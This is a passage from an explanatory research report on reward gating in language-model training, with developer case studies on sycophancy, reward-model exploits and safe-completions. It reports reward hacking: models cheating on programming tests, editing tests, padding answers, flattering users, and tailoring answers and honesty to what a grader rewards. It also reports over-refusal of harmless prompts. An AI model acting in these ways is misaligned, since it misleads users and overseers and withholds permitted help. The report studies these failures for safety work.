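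reward = R × A^γ

where R is the reward model's score and γ sets how severe the gate is.

The tests covered sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), padding, and cheating on programming tests. Among answers with similarly high rewards, the auditor gave genuine ones an average score of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave them averages of 0.78 and 0.34. At the best setting for each problem, genuine answers kept 79% to 82% of their reward, and exploits kept 5% to 7%.

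For Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training had increased the average answer length in the padding test from 142 to 341 tokens. With the gate, the average was 157 tokens, and the answers overlapped slightly more with the reference summaries. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers, without a gate, gave an average of 184 tokens. On the programming tests, the policy cheated 18.4% of the time with the gate and 32.3% with the retrained reward model. Using the exploits to build a separate gate worked better than using them to correct the score.

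The best value of γ was 2 for sycophancy and padding and 3 for programming. Above those values, exploits continued to decline, but good answers also suffered. The average auditor scores suggest this is because exploits have little reward left to lose by then, so raising γ further mainly reduces the reward for genuine answers. When γ goes from 2 to 3, an answer with a score of 0.89 goes from keeping 79% of its reward to keeping 70%, while an exploit with a score of 0.21 goes from 4% to 1%.

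The next table lists the gates by what decides whether they open.

| Trial | Condition | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Correct answer or working program | Answer check or program tests |
| Verma | Word overlap with the correct answer | A program |
| Damani and colleagues, bug fixing | Tests pass | A program |
| Damani and colleagues, countdown | Tests pass, and the answer resembles the demonstrations | Tests that the policy can edit, and a trained model |
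| Tu and colleagues | Correct proof | A judge with a reference solution |
| Xu and colleagues | Enough answers meet the criteria | The policy's reference model |
| Beigi and colleagues | Answer looks genuine | A trained model |

Only the first three remove the judge from the gate. In the others, the policy can still benefit from a model's mistakes, although a reference solution or adversarial training may make those mistakes rarer. Deciding whether a medical answer gives suitably urgent advice would usually require a judge, so a gate would probably achieve less there than it did in the successful trials with objective checks.

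The auditor would also be hard to copy in ordinary rubric training, because it needs access to the scoring model's activations, which a commercial judge doesn't normally provide.

### Hard and smooth gates

A hard gate either passes a reward in full or blocks it, while a smooth gate can also pass part of it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that the two are equivalent when the gating score can only be 0 or 1, because multiplying the reward by that score either keeps it or removes it.

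Evidence conflicts on whether hard or soft gates work better for graded scores. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, which trained on such a score, smooth multiplication shortened answers without lowering the main reward, while hard thresholds gave lower rewards and overly short answers. Tu and colleagues got better results with a hard gate. Their policy solved 45.65% of problems with the hard gate, 41.30% with a soft gate that allowed some reward for wrong proofs, and 39.13% with no gate.

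That difference is small. Training used 105 of the dataset's 151 problems, and the hard gate's lead over the soft one equals two of the remaining 46. A plausible reason for the lead is that the soft gate still rewarded some wrong proofs with high reasoning ratings. Without a gate, 34.2% of wrong proofs were rated 3 or more for reasoning. A convincing but wrong proof should get no reward, whereas two answers on either side of an arbitrary quality threshold may be almost equally good. Whether an answer tells a patient to seek emergency care is closer to the first case, so a hard gate seems the better choice for it.

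Verma prefers a smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. GRPO doesn't need a differentiable reward, since it uses only the numerical reward of each sampled answer. In practice, a smooth gate helps because it can give partly correct answers different scores, so fewer groups end in a tie.

Standard GRPO can cancel the effect of a smooth gate. Suppose all eight answers to a question have an F1 of 0.1 and differ only in grounding. The gate shrinks those differences to about 5% of their original size, but GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which has shrunk by the same factor, so the advantages are the same as without a gate. In countdown, a response that earned 0.05 by editing the test would likewise get a large advantage in a group of honest failures. Damani and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation, which may have helped their product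 to work.

Multiplying by a gate can also weaken a penalty when the gated part is negative. If a reward model scores an exploit at −1, a gate of 0.05 raises its reward to −0.05. Damani and colleagues avoided a related problem by choosing a discriminator score that is always positive, so passing the tests could never lower the policy's reward. Verma's formula doesn't guarantee this. A perfect answer has a gate of 0.73, so net penalties above about 1.37 would push its reward below 0, which is what a completely wrong answer gets.

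### Gating an answer or a whole group

When a gate applies to each answer, GRPO can compare answers that pass with those that fail and so train the policy to pass. The group gate used by Xu and colleagues blocks updates from the worst groups, but once a group passes, the criteria no longer affect which of its answers the update favours.

A gate on the whole group of answers can therefore let through an answer that a safety gate is supposed to stop. Suppose a rubric has five criteria, one of which is emergency advice, and the policy writes eight answers. The two with the highest R3 each meet the other four criteria but omit the emergency advice, while a lower-ranked answer includes it. Every criterion is then met by at least one answer, and the top two each meet 80% of the criteria, so training accepts the group and reinforces the two unsafe answers.

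Even so, the policies learned to meet more of the criteria. On medical questions outside the training set, the share they met rose from 51.7% to 77.6%. Xu and colleagues compared only the untrained model with the full method, so part of this gain may come from R3 rather than the gate.

A group gate has the advantage of skipping groups in which every answer is poor. Without it, R3 still ranks those answers, and GRPO turns small differences between them into a strong update. A designer could use both kinds of gate, one on each answer for safety and one on the group to skip cases where the main score isn't meaningful.

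### Combining verdicts in code or asking the judge to do it

All of these trials combine their signals in code. The alternative is to write the whole condition into one criterion, such as "tells the patient to call 911 and does so before anything else", and let the judge decide whether both parts hold. This is risky because about a third of the false credit in the Scale AI experiment went to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion. ProRubric also gave one verdict on several requirements, and did better than adding up separate scores, but its judge had a written list of faults that should fail an answer.

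With separate verdicts, code can enforce the AND exactly, so a judge can't give credit for the whole condition after finding only half of it. But mistakes accumulate, as with GEAR's hard gates. If the judge wrongly rejects each criterion 10% of the time, an answer that meets all five fails a strict gate 41% of the time. If the gate needs only three of the five, as in the 60% rule, the answer fails less than 1% of the time. But that rule can also accept an answer that fails the most important criterion.

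Making only the safety criterion compulsory and giving partial credit for the rest could limit both problems. Code could also check the parts of the condition that don't need judgement. For instance, a judge could quote the sentence advising the patient to seek emergency care, and a program could confirm that the sentence appears in the answer and measure how far from the start it begins. Advice at character 2,165 would then fail whatever the judge thought of its position. None of these trials tested such a gate.

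### When nothing passes

Verma warns that if correctness is close to zero for almost every answer, a strict gate removes nearly all credit for good behaviour and training stalls. In one run on difficult competition mathematics, a 32-billion-parameter model with a pass-or-fail reward learned nothing on about 70% of steps because all eight answers were wrong. Verma advises fine-tuning the model on good examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

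It also helps to keep the main reward outside the gate. In the formulas used by Verma and by Li and colleagues, a correct answer earns points regardless of the gate, which controls only the extra rewards. F1 can still rank partly correct answers when the gate is nearly closed. Simply multiplying the two scores removes this fallback, because a zero on either makes the whole reward zero.

For agents that carry out long tasks on websites, Verma suggests leaving some terms always on:

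reward = success + format + safety − repeated actions + g × (efficiency + quality of the route)

The gate g would be soft at first and become hard once the agent succeeds some of the time. However, a failing agent may learn to pursue any points it can still collect. Verma gives the example of a format reward that reaches its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. Always-on penalties are safer in this respect, because an answer can avoid losing points but can't earn any from them.

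Xu and colleagues skip groups that fail the gate, which discards little training data if few groups fail. Their gate rejected 19.6% of groups on paper revision and 10.4% on medical questions, and the rate fell as the policy improved. If a policy rarely passed the gate, training would skip most of its groups.

Another option is to help the policy pass during training and withdraw the help later. Tu and colleagues put solutions to earlier parts of a problem into the training prompt and tested the policy without them. Accuracy rose from 30.4% to 39.1% with solutions written by another model and to 45.7% with human ones. Something similar might work for medical rubrics, since the policy in the *RuACT* experiments usually met a missed criterion once the prompt included it. The policy would still have to learn to meet the criterion when the prompt no longer included it.

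## Developers' reports on models they trained

Most of the experiments so far trained small open models that nobody released as products. Developers have reported similar failures in much larger models, some of them already in public use. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety.

### Reassurance in every reply

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), the AI company Anthropic described replacing human labels for harmlessness with a judge's choices. The judge chose between two replies using a written principle, such as a request to pick the less harmful one. Anthropic trained a preference model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then used that model's score as the reward.

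Policies trained for too long could become overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts. They could also add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of these replies. One policy included this kind of reassurance in its reply to a user who asked whether white people are superior to other races.

Anthropic rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies, and drew at random from 16 principles instead of always using one. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so Anthropic limited them to between 40% and 60%. With the usual sigmoid preference model, a 99% verdict corresponds to a score difference of log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6, and a 60% verdict to only 0.41. The limit therefore reduces the largest score differences implied by the training labels to less than a tenth of their size. Anthropic judged most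 of these remedies by reading samples, so it's unclear how much each one helped.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

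OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a later, fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

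OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a weighted average shows how adding user ratings can lead to a higher reward for flattery. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. Once user ratings make up more than a quarter of the reward, the flattering answer gets the higher total, even though its primary score is lower.

Most of OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Its evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide, and none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward, so the trial was a poor independent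 check.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

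According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy and used the scores as part of the reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the reasoning version. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users of the fast version and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI doesn't say in its discussion of these results whether the same judge supplied the reward and measured the improvement.

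Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI traced this to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal happened to favour creature metaphors. Responses in that personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other responses. The pattern also spread to ChatGPT's other modes.

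OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. According to its *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. The case resembles the CHERRL runs that rewarded particular words, except that nobody introduced the flaw deliberately. It also shows that a flawed reward can affect models and settings it was never meant for.

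### A judge that improved knowledge and damaged translation

The most detailed account of a developer training on a judge comes from the company Gnani.AI. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for English and eight Indian languages, along with experimental versions that the company did not release. The company trained one of these versions against a judge with 26 billion parameters. For each prompt, this version generated 16 answers. The company arranged them in a ring and had the judge compare each answer only with its two neighbours, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair. Each answer appeared once in first position and once in second, which cancelled any preference the judge had for one position.

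This judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers. A judge about nine times its size scored 87.3. Training against the smaller judge raised the policy's score by 13.2 points on a programming benchmark and by 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. These benchmarks have right answers, so measuring the gains doesn't depend on the judge's scores.

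In translation into English, the share of output in the correct script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the policy often copied the Indian-language source text instead of translating it. The reward included a term for using a consistent script, but this did not prevent the problem.

The policy also became wordier on tasks where it had to extract a short answer from a passage. It wrapped the answer in a sentence, typically adding 9 to 17 tokens, and its F1 score, which measures word overlap, fell by 24 to 38 points. If the policy adds 13 words to a correct three-word answer, recall is still perfect, but only 3 of the 16 words match, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.32. The correct answer appeared about as often as before, so a reader might not mind the extra words. Returning the original text to a user who asked for an English translation would be a more serious failure.

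Training can damage a behaviour that the reward doesn't adequately protect, even when no judge is involved. Gnani.AI trained its released model with rewards that programs could check, and none of them required the answer to be in the requested language. The share of extraction questions in Indian languages that the model answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

Attempts to control length also went wrong. The judge never saw the policy's hidden reasoning, so Raj and colleagues added a bonus for the shortest reasoning. Its average length dropped from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. A reward for staying close to a target length shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the score on a mathematics competition by more than 25 points. The version they kept penalises only reasoning that exceeds a generous limit. HealthBench's length adjustment, by contrast, keeps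 adding points as an answer shrinks below 2,000 characters, so training directly on that score could create the same kind of incentive to shorten.

Raj and colleagues also used programs instead of the judge to score answers to 30% of the prompts. When all 16 answers to a problem passed or all failed, training discarded the group. If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 answers pass with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. Training discarded between 35% and 49% of the program-scored groups and none of the judge-scored ones, so the programs' share of the training signal was closer to 20%. A pass-or-fail safety gate used on only some prompts could lose part of its influence in the same way.

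The developers had more success with on-policy distillation from the version of the model from before training on the judge. This recovered 81% of the loss across six benchmarks and kept much of the gain, although the prompts included no translation or extraction tasks. Averaging the weights of the two versions took less compute but recovered only 41% of the loss on extraction, compared with 84% for distillation. Moving the weights further in the direction they had moved during training on the judge made the loss 36% worse. Distillation also had drawbacks, including a 4.8-point drop on school mathematics in Indian languages.

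The judge's reliability remains uncertain. Gnani.AI trained and tested it with preferences from other models and hadn't compared it with the preferences of people who speak these languages. The judge's score on another benchmark also dropped by 4.6 points when a length limit cut off some of its answers before it gave a verdict.

### Following the grader's wishes

A policy can earn a reward without representing it, for example by learning to use a phrase that scores well. It might also learn to work out what the grader rewards, where a grader is any program or judge that scores it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one of their examples, a version of an OpenAI model from late in training was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and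 the model answered 4.

Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to measure this, because the model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, changed the belief instead. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain way of writing loops in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

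grader gap = rate of the first style when the grader prefers it − rate of the first style when the grader prefers the alternative

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap near 0, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap. Familiarity alone shouldn't create a gap, since both copies read about both styles.

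Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap grew from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed small, so the late checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

They also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the work. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early one's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

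To validate the measure, they tested it on models with known habits. Training gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards raised its average gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points. On short programming tasks, models trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership showed the largest gaps in favour of the authority each was trained to please.

These results come from one training run, and the coding tests measure a preference about minor matters. The tested checkpoints also hadn't gone through the safety training that a released model gets. But if safety training works by rewarding good behaviour, a reward-seeking policy could learn to behave well only when it expects a grader to reward it. OpenAI used such rewards for honesty in GPT-5. It gave the reasoning version impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. When the tools for a browsing task were broken,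 GPT-5's reasoning version had a deception rate of 11%, compared with 61% for o3. The experiments on o3 checkpoints suggest also testing whether a model trained this way stays honest when its beliefs about its grader change.

### Safe-completions: multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI had tried adding safety to helpfulness before it multiplied them. For the earlier method, Mu, Helyar and colleagues, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used a judge to estimate the probability that simple statements about a reply were true, such as "the reply contains judgmental language". The total reward was

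reward = helpfulness score + sum of wᵢφᵢ

where φᵢ is a probability, or a combination of several, and wᵢ is its weight. Some of the combinations were products. An ideal refusal, for instance, has to decline the request and also avoid judgmental language, so this additive reward already contained small conjunctions. A program fitted the weights to synthetic examples so that the total would rank ideal replies above flawed ones and flawed ones above unacceptable ones.

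In a human evaluation of three large policies, the results were:

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

An additive reward can therefore strike a reasonable balance if its designers fit the weights to the behaviour they want. The human labels also needed correcting, because too few of the labelled comparisons showed a refusal of a harmless request as a bad answer. As a result, the policy in Mu and colleagues' first attempt refused every harmless prompt in the test set while achieving a perfect safety score.

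OpenAI introduced safe-completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models learned to decide from the request whether to comply fully or refuse. This works poorly for dual-use requests, where the same information could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that o3 answered a technical request in full but refused a differently worded request for the same information. Safe-completion training evaluates the reply rather than the user's presumed intent.

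The first stage teaches the model by example to answer directly, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest safe alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both lie between 0 and 1. The safety score is 1 for a reply that fully follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a minor one. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives.

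Detail in the medical cases was mostly harmless in itself but crowded out urgent advice, whereas detail in an answer to a dual-use request can itself be dangerous. In its evaluation, OpenAI instructs the judge to leave safety aside when grading helpfulness and to give the top grade to "clear, detailed, on-point guidance". If the helpfulness model used in training scores answers similarly, only the safety score can stop the policy from adding dangerous detail.

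Some invented scores show how this works:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail, clear violation | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Full detail, minor violation | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.65 |
| General overview | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

The product and the sum put these five replies in the same order. The choice of rule made a large difference in the ten-criterion rubric because safety was only a tenth of the score, whereas here it is half of the sum. The order under the sum depends on the weights. If helpfulness counts double, the clear violation scores 1.90 and overtakes the refusal with alternatives, at 1.80. Doubling the helpfulness score in the product doesn't change the order, which is an advantage when nobody knows the right weights.

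The product also has the weakness seen in the ten-criterion example, where safety earned less when safe answers contained little else. If the only safe reply a model can write is a bare refusal, it earns only 0.05 more for refusing than for a clear violation. Rewarding indirect helpfulness raises that difference to 0.40 in the example, so the bonus for good alternatives also strengthens the incentive to be safe.

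Because the safety score is graded, some violations can still increase the reward. The detailed reply earns a higher reward than the overview whenever its safety score is above 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. A hard gate that required full compliance would prevent this, but it would also penalise a minor violation as heavily as a severe one.

### What the comparison found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. For the controlled pair, they trained one version of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini to refuse and another with safe-completions, keeping the architecture, the other training and the amount of safety training the same. The second pair was o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5, which differ in many other ways.

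The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered each prompt four times. In the controlled pair, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and kept it about the same on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

Only safe replies were scored for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4. In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a full point on malicious ones. The scale helps explain the larger gain, since a bare refusal gets 1, a reply that teaches the user about safety gets 2, and one with useful alternatives gets 3. The training aimed to replace bare refusals with informative ones, so the models could gain a point or two without answering any more of the request.

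OpenAI also hired people to compare replies to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy or know which model had written which reply:

| Model | Share of replies rated safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled, safe-completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
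| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. This is stronger evidence than a judge's scores alone, because people using their own standards found the replies more helpful and no less safe. The share of replies with the worst safety rating fell by a third in the controlled pair, and GPT-5's share was half of o3's.

The remaining failures were generally milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On the main set of prompts, the shift towards milder harm also appeared when Yuan and colleagues counted all replies, including the safe ones. This matters because the share among unsafe replies alone could fall if a model simply made more minor mistakes.

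Safety got slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour in the controlled pair. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. That would fit a graded safety score, which lets a very helpful reply with a small violation get a higher reward than a plain refusal, but they did not test this explanation.

The fast version of GPT-5 had more mixed results than the reasoning version. It was significantly safer than GPT-4o on illicit behaviour, which OpenAI attributes to safe-completions, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's reviewers considered the sexual violations low in severity.

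None of these comparisons tested multiplying scores against adding them. The controlled pair compared two whole methods, which differed in their example replies, in whether training scored the refusal decision or the reply itself, and in whether a refusal could earn points for being useful. Any of these differences could account for the improvement. Only the much smaller trials described earlier compared multiplication with addition directly.

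Both factors come from reward models, so the model being trained can still earn reward from their mistakes, as with the other gates that rely on a model. Even without such mistakes, this reward might not penalize a medical answer that buries the advice to call 911. Such an answer may not violate a content policy, and a helpfulness model that gives higher scores to detailed answers could rate it highly.

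### Does OpenAI still multiply the scores?

In *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI presented safe-completions as a step beyond rule-based rewards and said it planned to continue the research. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (December 2025) described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) likewise described the model's approach as similar to that of earlier models in the series.

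By September 2026, OpenAI was also using "safe completion" to name a test result. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a safe completion rate, the share of cases where the model's reply and actions comply with the safety policy. This rate doesn't include helpfulness, so OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals separately. It reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 on both measures.

These statements show that OpenAI kept the general approach, but they don't include a reward formula. OpenAI could have pursued the same goal in later models with a weighted sum, a constraint or another rule, so the multiplied reward is documented only for the models in the August 2025 paper.

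### How much weight these reports can bear

A developer's admission is good evidence that a failure can happen outside a laboratory. OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem that forced it to withdraw an update, and many users had seen the flattery. The admission is weaker evidence about the cause, because the GPT-4o update combined several changes and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. To confirm that the user ratings contributed to the flattery, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them and keep everything else in the update.

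Developers also choose what to publish, so nobody can estimate from these cases how often training on a judge goes wrong. A company can easily spot goblins in a model's answers, but it may never notice a flaw that makes answers slightly worse on one subject. Gnani.AI's paper is unusually informative because it includes failed runs and measurements of what each one damaged.

Outsiders have a harder time checking a developer's reported successes than its reported failures. The prompts in the safe-completions study came from private ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI wrote the policy that defined a safe reply. Public benchmarks allow independent checks, which are useful because developers make mistakes. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

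With a small addition to its controlled experiment, OpenAI could settle whether multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores works better than adding them. It would train two copies of a model with the same examples, prompts, safety model and helpfulness model, multiplying the scores for one copy and adding them with fitted weights for the other. Outside reviewers could then compare the replies, including medical replies that are dangerous because of what they leave until last.
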